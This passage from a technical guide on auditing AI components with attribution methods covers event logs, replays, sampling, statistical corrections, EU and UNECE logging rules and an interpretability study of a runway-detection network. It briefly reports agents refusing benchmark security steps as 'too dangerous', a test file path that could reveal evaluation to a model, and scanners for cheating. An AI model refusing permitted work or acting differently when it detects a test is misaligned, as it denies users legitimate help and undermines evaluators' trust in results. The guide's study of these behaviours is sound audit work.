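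Engineers also need an independent reference to calculate the position error. If they compare two of the car's own position estimates, the result will be close to zero when both estimates are wrong in the same way. A survey-grade positioning device or a later measurement of the scene would give a better value for the loss.

Suppose a software update then changes how the system calculates confidence, so that the same image gets a score of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The first error model now predicts an error of 5 m, and the part attributed to confidence falls from 8 m to 5 m, although the glare and the true error haven't changed. This would look like an improvement on a monitoring plot unless the auditor had marked the date of the update. The auditor should check what each field means in the new version and refit the error model before comparing its scores.

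### Cases that the log leaves out

Event-triggered logs omit uneventful cases, so an auditor who uses only the stored records will misjudge what is normal. Suppose glare and rain each occur during 10% of driving, independently of each other. Both lower the confidence score, and the log stores a record whenever either is present. The log then covers 19% of the driving, and about 53% of its records contain glare.

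These records would be poor reference data because glare is more common in them than in ordinary driving. For an error model of 10 × glare, glare's share of the error in a case with full glare should be 10 × (1 − 0.10) = 9.0 m relative to ordinary driving. Relative to the stored records, it is only 10 × (1 − 0.53) = 4.7 m.

The selection also creates a false relationship between rain and glare. Glare appears in 10% of the stored records with rain and in all of those without it. This is because the log stores a record without rain only if it has glare. With conditional Shapley values, dry weather would count as a sign of glare.

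The remedy is to store a random sample of the moments that trigger nothing. If the log keeps one in 100 of them, the auditor can count each one 100 times. Of every 10,000 moments, the log then holds 1,900 that triggered a record and 81 others. After weighting, the share of moments with glare returns to 10%. The auditor needs to know the sampling rate, so the log should record that too.

Logging a sensor only when its value changes has a similar effect. CEN's draft lists a change in a sensor reading as an example of an event. Suppose a pump stays at 60°C for 50 minutes and then warms steadily to 70°C over the next ten. A log with one entry per degree has 11 entries that average 65°C, but the pump's average temperature over the hour was 60.8°C. The auditor can correct this by weighting each entry by how long its value lasted.

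Researchers can also remove cases after the system has logged them. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before one of their analyses, which makes sense when checking whether a test worked. An auditor investigating failures should keep these runs, because the crash that cut a run short may be one of those failures.

### Records that could never occur

KernelSHAP and permutation importance create unusual combinations of values. In sensor data, these combinations may represent a real fault, such as a stuck sensor, but many log fields depend on each other by definition. For example, if one field shows that the car issued a takeover request and another shows that four seconds have passed since then, changing only the first to "no" creates a record that working software could never write.

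An error model will still give an output for such a record, but its training data contains no similar cases. Two error models that agree on every real record can give quite different outputs for it, and their attributions will differ too. An auditor can avoid this by treating the linked fields as one group and replacing them together.

Agent logs have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a tool reported that a file was missing and the agent spent its next six steps looking for it. If the auditor changes the tool's result to "file found" but keeps the six steps, the log no longer makes sense. The auditor has to restart the agent from the changed result.

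### Turning free text into inputs

Most attribution methods for tables can't use an agent's log directly. Someone first has to turn the text into fields, such as whether the agent refused a step or how many tool calls failed. The method can then assign shares only to the fields that person chose to extract.

Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a set of tests in which some error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that the path could reveal to the model that it was being tested. An auditor who recorded the number of errors but not their wording would have missed this.

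Classifying the text in logs is also difficult. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of computer-security puzzles. They read some of the logs and found that agents had declined certain steps as "too dangerous". They then searched for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others because the models worded their refusals in many different ways.

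A hypothetical set of 400 runs shows how such misses affect the result. The agent refuses a step in 100 runs and fails 90% of those, compared with 30% of the other 300, a difference of 60 percentage points. A search flags half of the refusals and, by mistake, 30 of the other runs. If failures are equally common among the refusals it finds and those it misses, the failure rate is 67.5% in the flagged runs and about 39% in the rest. The difference falls to 28 points, and a model fitted to the flags would understate the importance of refusals.

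A language model used as a scanner can recognise refusals that a phrase search misses, but it is also a learned component and can make mistakes. According to Dubois and colleagues, such scanners are promising for some signals, including explicit signs of cheating, and work best with human checks. The auditor should label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs by hand and report the scanner's error rates beside the attribution. They should also use the same scanner version throughout, since a new version can change the fields even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

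### Joining the records for a replay

To test whether glare caused the position error, an auditor has to combine the car's records and rerun the software. The auditor first has to put the records on a common clock. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, and a car at 50 km/h travels 24 m in 1.7 seconds.

The event data recorder is the hardest to align because it doesn't have to store the date or time. An auditor can compare its speeds with those in the driving log and choose the clock difference $\delta$ that makes them agree best:

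$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_i\bigl[s_{\text{recorder}}(t_i)-s_{\text{log}}(t_i+\delta)\bigr]^2$$

Here $s$ is the speed in each record and $t_i$ is the time of each sample relative to the crash. The method works well if the car braked or accelerated in a distinctive way. If it drove at a steady 50 km/h, every value of $\delta$ fits equally well, and the auditor needs another shared event, such as the DSSAD's collision flag.

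Some timing uncertainty will remain because UNECE's tolerance allows a sample labelled one second before the crash to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 50 km/h, the car covers 15 m in those 1.1 seconds. The auditor should repeat the attribution with several plausible time alignments. An input that ranks first in only one of them is a weak lead.

The auditor also needs a snapshot of the exact input. A compressed copy of the camera image may lack the detail that caused the model's error. Ten 2 MB images a second add up to 72 GB an hour, so keeping everything is often impractical, but the 14 seconds around a trigger take only 280 MB. If the model has a memory, as the compressor controller did, the snapshot must also include its contents.

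The replay must use the software version that was running at the time, with the same image processing, thresholds and settings. The auditor then works through these steps:

1. Run the saved input without any changes and compare the result with the log. In the glare example, the replay should return a confidence of 0.2 and the same wrong position.
2. If the results differ by more than the software's normal random variation, look for missing inputs or a wrong version before going further.
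3. Remove the glare from the image, leave the rest unchanged and run the software again.
4. Make a different edit of similar size as a control, for example by brightening a part of the road without glare.

If removing the glare cuts the error from 8 m to 0.5 m and the control edit leaves it near 8 m, the glare very likely caused most of the error. The software recalculates the confidence score in each run, so the replay creates no impossible combination of glare and confidence. The edited image may still be unlike the images the model was trained on, which is why the control is necessary.

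A replay is valid only as long as the saved inputs match what the system would have received. If the corrected position makes the car steer differently, the next recorded image no longer matches what the camera would capture, and the auditor needs a simulator from then on. An agent's recorded tool results are valid until the agent makes a different tool call. Agents also vary from run to run, so a fair comparison takes many runs with the original input and many with the changed one.

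### Logging rules as of October 2026

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, says these logs are for detecting risks and major modifications, monitoring systems after sale, and helping organisations oversee the systems they use.

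Article 12 was originally due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, Article 12 will not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 of the Act largely leaves vehicles to their own approval rules.

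A log could comply with Article 12 and still be of little use for attribution. The Article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, it states the purpose of the log and lets the provider decide which fields are needed.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging in general. National bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The German standards institute DIN now lists a 2026 edition on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, with the European version still at the final-draft stage.

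According to VDE's summary of the earlier draft, logging starts during normal operation, automated monitoring or human intervention. The log must include error codes, the severity of each error, retries and recovery steps. These fields are useful when the system detects a fault. The silent failures in the driving study might have produced no error code, so an auditor would still need the inputs and outputs recorded when operation seemed normal.

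The second standard is CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, written to support the AI Act. Its public enquiry began on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first postponed date. Until the EU cites the final standard in its Official Journal, following it will not give providers a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

Under the draft's demanding definition of traceability, an authority or provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If the possible harm is irreversible, providers must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. That could take far longer for a model that predicts death within fifteen years than for a pump detector. The draft may still change after the enquiry.

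For automated cars, the main development is a draft UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that it sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles. The draft also has an annex on the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and UNECE amended that annex in April with a correction on camera images.

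The regulation is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect in late January 2027. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that the final June version amended the data-recording specifications after the April correction on camera images, so engineers should take the recording intervals from the final version.

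The rules for event data recorders are also changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a 2026 proposal to revise the definitions and triggers in Regulation 160. At a meeting in June, governments and industry still disagreed about sampling rates. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules further stages of this work for March 2027 and November 2028. Cars approved under different versions may therefore record the same field at different rates, and an auditor who combines their data should note which version applied to each car.

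## Designing and documenting an attribution audit

The table compares eight audits from hospitals, spacecraft, vehicles and industry.

| Component | What the researchers attributed | True cause known in advance? | How they checked the finding | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-room scheduler | Error on each procedure | Only for the swapped room labels | Traced it to the record system and to changes in practice | No repair reported |
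| Ventilator-weaning network | Prediction | No | Compared the ranking with the literature and clinicians' opinion | Nothing as a result of the ranking |
| Hospital discharge model | Prediction, by word | No | Retrained with flagged words masked, without a control | Fewer false alarms, more missed discharges |
| Chest X-ray models | Prediction, by pixel | No, but they suspected a shortcut | Edited the images, with random patches as a control | No repair reported |
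| Spacecraft fault detector | Correct detections | Yes | Compared the top inputs with the planted fault | No repair reported |
| Driving model | Deviation predicted by an error model | Yes | Compared the top inputs with the degradation applied | No repair reported |
| Compressor controller | Sum of the setpoints | No | Compared the ranking with slopes and an undertrained controller | No repair reported |
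| Crash-report model at Facebook | Errors, described by rules | No | Gave the model additional inputs | Fewer errors |

Only the Facebook engineers reported a repair that reduced a model's errors. The procedure proposed below combines the checks in the table and adds some that were missing. None of the eight audits followed all of it.

### The question, the component and the error

An audit should start from a decision that someone has to make, such as whether a plant can leave its pump-fault detector connected to the shutdown circuit. The decision determines the audit's question. Explaining why the detector missed particular bearing faults calls for loss attribution, but checking whether it would still work with a dead temperature sensor only requires a test with the sensor disconnected. Writing the question down before computing any scores keeps auditors from later choosing a question to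 fit the most striking score.

The auditor next decides where the component begins and ends. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pai's component includes the neural network, the software that prepares the video, and the software that confirms a sign from a run of 12 images. An earlier analysis of a similar design had assigned the confirmation step to the brake controller. An auditor who examined only the network would miss cases where the confirmation software rejected a sign that the network had detected.

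The same example shows why the auditor should define an error by its consequence. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The network can miss the sign in a few of the 12 images without harm, as long as it detects it in enough of the others. The auditor should therefore attribute the component's failure to confirm a sign in time. Attributing the loss on each image instead could let harmless misses dominate the result.

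Pai also derives a limit on how often the component may fail. The safety assessment allows missed signs on at most 4 flights in 10,000, and a flight encounters two such signs on average, so the component may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. An auditor can use a limit like this to judge whether an error that the attribution explains is common enough to affect the decision.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample shows how the component usually behaves, but it may contain none of the rare cases that matter most. If a condition is present in a fraction $p$ of cases, the probability that a random sample of $n$ cases misses it is

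$$(1-p)^n$$

A sample of 300 cases has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$) of missing a condition present in 1% of cases. For a condition present in 0.1% of cases, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases to get the same risk. In general, the sample size required for a 5% risk is about three divided by the frequency of the condition.

One example of a condition is rarely enough to study it. To be 95% sure of getting at least ten examples of a condition that occurs in 1% of cases, the auditor has to draw about 1,570 cases. Failures may be rarer still, because the component may fail in only some of the cases where the condition occurs. If cold starts make up 1% of cases and the detector fails in a fifth of them, those failures make up 0.2% of all cases, and a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none.

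Sampling rare conditions separately usually takes less work. Suppose the auditor draws 50 cold starts and 250 other cases, and the detector is wrong in 30% of the cold starts and 2% of the others. The sample contains 20 errors, an error rate of 6.7%. To estimate the error rate in normal operation, the auditor has to weight each group by its share of normal operation, which gives 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.3%. Averages of attributions need the same weights.

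The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how developers can divide a system's operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, collect data for each, and demand lower error rates where errors would cause more harm. An auditor can sample from the same catalogue. A plain random sample is still useful because it may contain conditions that nobody listed.

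Missed detections don't appear in a list of the detector's alarms, so they need a separate search. For the pump, they may appear in maintenance records or when technicians open a machine for another reason. Technicians can also open 300 pumps chosen at random from those with no alarm. If they find no faults, the fault rate among such pumps is below about 1% with 95% confidence, as with the 300 spacecraft positions.

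All these figures assume independent cases. Three hundred readings from one pump on one afternoon give the auditor little more information than a single reading, so the sample should cover many pumps and days. The cases should also not appear in the model's training data. *I-SAFE* (Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici, 2026), a method for auditing scientific models, keeps the audit data entirely separate from the training data.

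### Reference data, groups and method

The auditor should justify the reference data in writing, since a different reference can move the whole attribution from one input to another. For example, if the audit is meant to explain why a pump-fault detector missed some faults, a sensible reference is a set of faults that it caught on pumps of the same type under the same load. The attribution then concentrates on the inputs that differed when the detector failed.

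The auditor should group correlated inputs before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, the auditor could choose groups that raise the rank of an input they already suspect. Correlations in the data can suggest groups, as can wiring diagrams and formulas, for example when three temperature inputs come from one sensor.

Grouping also saves computing time. A detector with 24 inputs has 16.8 million coalitions, and putting the inputs into eight groups reduces that to 256. With 20 reference records, an exact calculation then takes 5,120 runs per case, or about five seconds if each run takes a millisecond. The result doesn't show which member of a group matters, so the auditor may have to test the members separately.

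The choice of method depends on these decisions, so it comes after them. Loss attribution suits an error with a known outcome, and permutation importance suits a question about average performance. If the engineers only need to know when to distrust the component, rules from an error model may be more useful than either. ISO/IEC's technical specification on explainability (2025) lists error analysis and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what changes) alongside methods that interpret a finished model.

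### Repeating the audit and planting a fault

The auditor should repeat the calculation with new random seeds, and also with new reference records drawn from the same population to see how much the scores depend on the choice of records. The auditor should report the range of scores from each check and call two inputs tied if their order in the ranking keeps changing.

Switching to a different kind of reference, such as healthy pumps instead of caught faults, is a separate check. The scores may change because the question has changed, so the auditor shouldn't average the new scores with the first set.

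Stable scores can still be wrong, so the audit needs planted faults. A colleague makes several copies of the data, adds a fault to some of them and doesn't tell the auditor which. The faults should resemble those the audit is meant to detect and include both missing and incorrect readings, since deleted signals were harder to trace than added ones in the language-model experiments.

The copies of the data without a planted fault show how often the auditor raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds a convincing suspect in four of ten clean copies, a convincing suspect in the real data is weak evidence of a fault. A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the auditor's success rate. An auditor who finds 11 out of 12 has a success rate of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to nearly 100%.

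### Correcting for many inputs

An auditor who tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because $1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each input to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but can cause the auditor to miss real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the inputs that the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

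$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here $q$ is the accepted proportion of false alarms. The auditor then reports the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. With $q=0.05$, the limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so the auditor reports all three inputs. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests on correlated sensors may not meet this requirement.

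The less strict procedure is suitable for choosing which inputs to investigate, because a false lead only adds some extra work. Bonferroni is safer for the final tests. If the auditor runs these tests on new cases, the correction needs to cover only the few inputs still under suspicion.

Attribution scores don't come with p-values, but an auditor can compute them by shuffling the labels "missed" and "caught" among the faults and counting how often the difference in an input's average score between the two groups is at least as large as with the real labels. With 399 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/400, which just reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The correction must count every input, period and subgroup that the auditor tested, including those left out of the final report.

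### Confirming a suspect and checking the repair

An attribution only identifies an input that may have influenced the component's output. To confirm that it did, the auditor reruns the component with that input changed, and again with a control change for comparison.

Tarantino and colleagues change inputs that matter according to outside knowledge, make the same kind of change to an equal number of other inputs, and compare the model's responses. They tested three models that predict how drugs bind to proteins. The models had similar accuracy, but only one responded significantly more coherently to changes in the protein's binding pocket than to changes elsewhere, and it did so on two of the three measures.

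One of the measures detects changes that an average would hide. For outputs $a_i$ before the change and $b_i$ after it, the measure is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\min_{\pi}\sum_i\bigl(b_{\pi(i)}-a_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(b_i-a_i\bigr)^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is any way of re-pairing the outputs. Suppose two pumps have outputs of 0.2 and 0.8. If the change raises both by 0.1, their order stays the same and the measure is 0. If the outputs swap, the average is still 0.5, but the measure is 1. The plant would now inspect the wrong pump first.

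Some suspected causes, such as a problem in the training data, are easier to confirm by retraining. But a retrained model's errors can change by chance, so the auditor should also retrain on the original data with several new seeds and compare those models with the ones retrained to test the suspected cause.

The last step is to check the repair on cases that were not used to find the fault. A repair designed around 30 known errors may fix only those 30. The auditor should also measure other kinds of error, such as false alarms, since a detector could avoid missing any faulty pump by raising an alarm for every pump.

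### What the record must hold

Another team should be able to repeat the audit from the record without asking the first team anything. The table lists what the record must contain, with an example for the pump-fault detector. All details in the example are invented.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | Why did the detector miss 30 of 120 bearing faults? The plant has to decide whether to keep automatic shutdown. |
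| Component and versions | Signal filter 2.1, detector 4.2, and the rule that requests a shutdown after three outputs above 0.5 |
| Error | No shutdown request within a minute of a bearing failure. The loss is 1 for a missed fault and 0 for a caught one. |
| Cases | All 120 faults from one year's maintenance records, none of them in the training data; 300 random healthy hours; 50 healthy cold starts |
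| Reference data | For each missed fault, 20 caught faults on pumps of the same type and load |
| Input groups | 24 inputs in eight groups, fixed before scoring |
| Method and settings | Exact marginal Shapley values of the loss, with 256 coalitions; software version and random seeds on file |
| Result and uncertainty | Temperature had the largest share in 22 of the 30 missed faults, and in 20 to 24 across five draws of reference records. |
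| Planted faults | The auditor found 11 of 12, and named a false suspect in one of ten clean copies. |
| Confirmation | With temperatures from a second thermometer, the detector caught 18 of the 30 (60%; 95% confidence interval 41% to 77%). A matched change to the load readings recovered two. |
| Negative results | Staff had suspected the vibration sensors, but correcting their readings recovered none. Twelve missed faults remain unexplained. |
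| Repair and fresh data | Technicians moved a temperature sensor away from a cold-air vent. The detector missed 3 of the next 40 faults (7.5%; interval 2% to 20%). False shutdowns went from two to three in 300 healthy hours. |
| Auditor and reviewer | The plant's safety team did the audit, and an outside engineer repeated it from the stored files. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the software, a sensor or the type of pump changes, or if the detector misses two faults in one month |

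The record must come with the files it mentions, including the inputs, true outcomes, reference records and code. If privacy rules prevent sharing patient data, the auditor can state in the record where the data are and who may grant access.

Negative results help readers judge the positive ones. Because 12 faults remain unexplained, the cold-air vent was probably not the only problem, so moving the sensor may not be enough to justify automatic shutdown. The entry on the vibration sensors is also useful because the next team might otherwise repeat that test.

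The miss rate fell from 25% to 7.5% after the repair, but if the 40 new faults all occurred in summer, warmer air could account for some of the improvement. The confidence interval for the repair doesn't include this uncertainty. The record should therefore give the dates of the cases, and the plant should check again in winter.

An audit can also become outdated even if no one at the plant changes anything. Lee and colleagues point out that some AI applications rely on models that an outside company maintains and may update without notice. The operator of such an application needs a way to detect updates, such as running a fixed set of inputs every day and comparing the outputs with stored ones.

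### What official texts require

The EU AI Act, the European aviation regulator's guidance and the National Academies report do not legally require attribution, but an audit could supply evidence that each calls for.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents, which include the system's version, the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the methods and data used in testing, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Many entries in the pump record would fit under these headings. The Annex doesn't specifically require the reference data for an attribution or the reasons for choosing them.

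The Annex's closest requirement to attribution is to describe what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider could use permutation importance to support this description, but the Annex does not specify a method. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where applicable, how the system can provide information that helps explain its output.

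These duties begin on the same postponed dates as the logging duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply to systems already in service only if the design later changes significantly. The Act applies directly to products such as medical devices, but civil aviation, rail and road vehicles mostly follow their own sector's laws.

For aviation, the guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA published the latest version of its AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Under AI assurance, it has a separate section on explainability during development and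 after operations.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The paper does not prescribe attribution or any other technique. The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA is using it to prepare binding rules.

EASA published the first proposal for those rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, an aviation company should agree with the regulator early on what evidence an audit must provide.

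The National Academies report has no legal force but comes closest to recommending attribution. It says it is important for engineers to be able to examine which input variables or image regions drive a classifier's predictions, so they can check for shortcuts. It also recommends mutation tests, which change the background of an image or randomly alter irrelevant inputs. The report finds both test data and explanation methods need to improve before engineers can reliably rule out spurious correlations. This supports using attribution together with direct tests.

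### Who should audit, and with what access

The National Academies recommend separating the team that verifies a system from the teams that specify and build it. The verification team should also set its own data requirements and have its own people collect the data. Otherwise, a gap in the developers' data could reappear in the audit. For example, if the developers never recorded a cold start, even an independent auditor who uses only their files won't find a cold-start fault.

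Lee and colleagues describe a similar division of work for safety cases, in which developers build the case, a government body or accredited outside organisation checks it, and a registry keeps each approved version. Attribution audits could work similarly, with the developers doing the first audit and an outside team repeating part of it.

Outside auditors know less about the plant than its own staff, who may already suspect a particular sensor. The dog-breed experiments suggest that telling reviewers about such a suspicion can help them notice a fault, but it can also narrow their search. An auditor could record a list of suspect inputs from the attribution scores alone, then ask the staff for their list and test both.

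The auditor must at least be able to run the whole component with changed inputs, because stored outputs don't show how it would have responded to a different input. To study errors, the auditor also needs the true outcomes. In the invented pump audit, one round of attribution takes 153,600 runs, which a vendor's online service might block or charge for, so the plant should agree on access in the purchase contract.

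If the vendor runs the component on the auditor's behalf, the auditor should check that the vendor is using the installed version. One way is to run 50 saved inputs on the plant's unit and compare the outputs with the vendor's. Confirming a suspect by retraining requires either more access, including to the training data and code, or a vendor willing to retrain under the auditor's instructions.

The audit software may need checking too. EASA proposes that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but should be qualified if people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification. The same reasoning applies to attribution tools. An auditor who tests a wrong score by rerunning the component loses only a little time, but a wrong score that goes untested into a safety case may help a dangerous system get approved.

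### When evidence from inside the network is needed

It can be hard to tell what a network relies on by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. A landing system, for example, may place the runway correctly in every test image while relying partly on the colours of the simulator that produced those images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reliance in a network that locates four runway points in an image. Another program would use these points to calculate the aircraft's position.

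The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, so that a combination of eight could approximate any patch. They then compared how often each pattern was active in images from a flight simulator and three mapping services. They classed the half of the patterns whose activity varied least across these sources as content, such as runway edges, and the other half as style, such as the texture of one simulator.

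To measure how much the network's final layer relies on a pattern $j$, they calculated

$$\text{score}_j=\lVert W d_j\rVert\times\mathbb{E}\,|x_j|$$

Here $d_j$ is the pattern, $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, and $x_j$ is how active the pattern is in a patch. The score is large if the layer responds strongly to the pattern and the pattern is often active. Content patterns accounted for 82% of the total score, which the researchers took as evidence that the network relies mostly on the runway itself.

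The 82% figure is less reassuring than it looks because steady patterns tend to be active more often. Suppose every content pattern is active in 8% of patches from all four sources, and every style pattern in 8% of patches from just one. Averaged over equally large sources, the style patterns are active in only 2% of patches. If the final layer responded equally to every pattern, content would still get 80% of the score. The paper doesn't report content's share with random weights in the final layer, a comparison that would show how much of the 82% comes from this effect.

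The score also did not distinguish a better network from a worse one. A second network, which the researchers did not pretrain on other images, had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the main one. Its content patterns received 80% of the score, and the difference from the main network's share was well within the variation between training runs. Valentin and colleagues say that the calculated position can be wrong by hundreds of metres when the error exceeds two pixels, and even the main network's median is close to that threshold.

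The researchers also built a monitor to run during flight. It checks whether enough of 34 selected patterns are active and rejects the network's output if they are not. It separated images containing the runway from images in which all four runway corners were out of view, with an AUC of 0.96. The test didn't measure whether the monitor catches large errors when the runway is in view, which a pilot would also need to know about. It also didn't cover the program that would first find the runway and crop the image, because the researchers simulated that step.

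Valentin and colleagues developed the method partly because they read EASA's guidance as calling for monitoring of a system's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. They acknowledge that if all four image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method would class that feature as content. The most direct test would be to switch off individual patterns and see whether the predicted runway points move, which they leave to future work.

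An auditor with a simulator could test for reliance on style without examining the network's internals, by rendering the same approach with different colours, haze and textures and measuring how far the predicted points move. If the points stay in place across the whole range of styles the aircraft will encounter, internal evidence adds little to this test.

The auditor needs internal evidence when they can't change the suspected feature without changing much else in the image, or when the regulator asks for evidence about the representation itself. Internal evidence can also help during flight, when nobody can calculate the error because the true runway position is unknown. To gather it, the auditor needs access to the network's weights and internal activity as well as the ability to run the network. They should confirm any suspicious pattern by switching the pattern off and rerunning the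 network.
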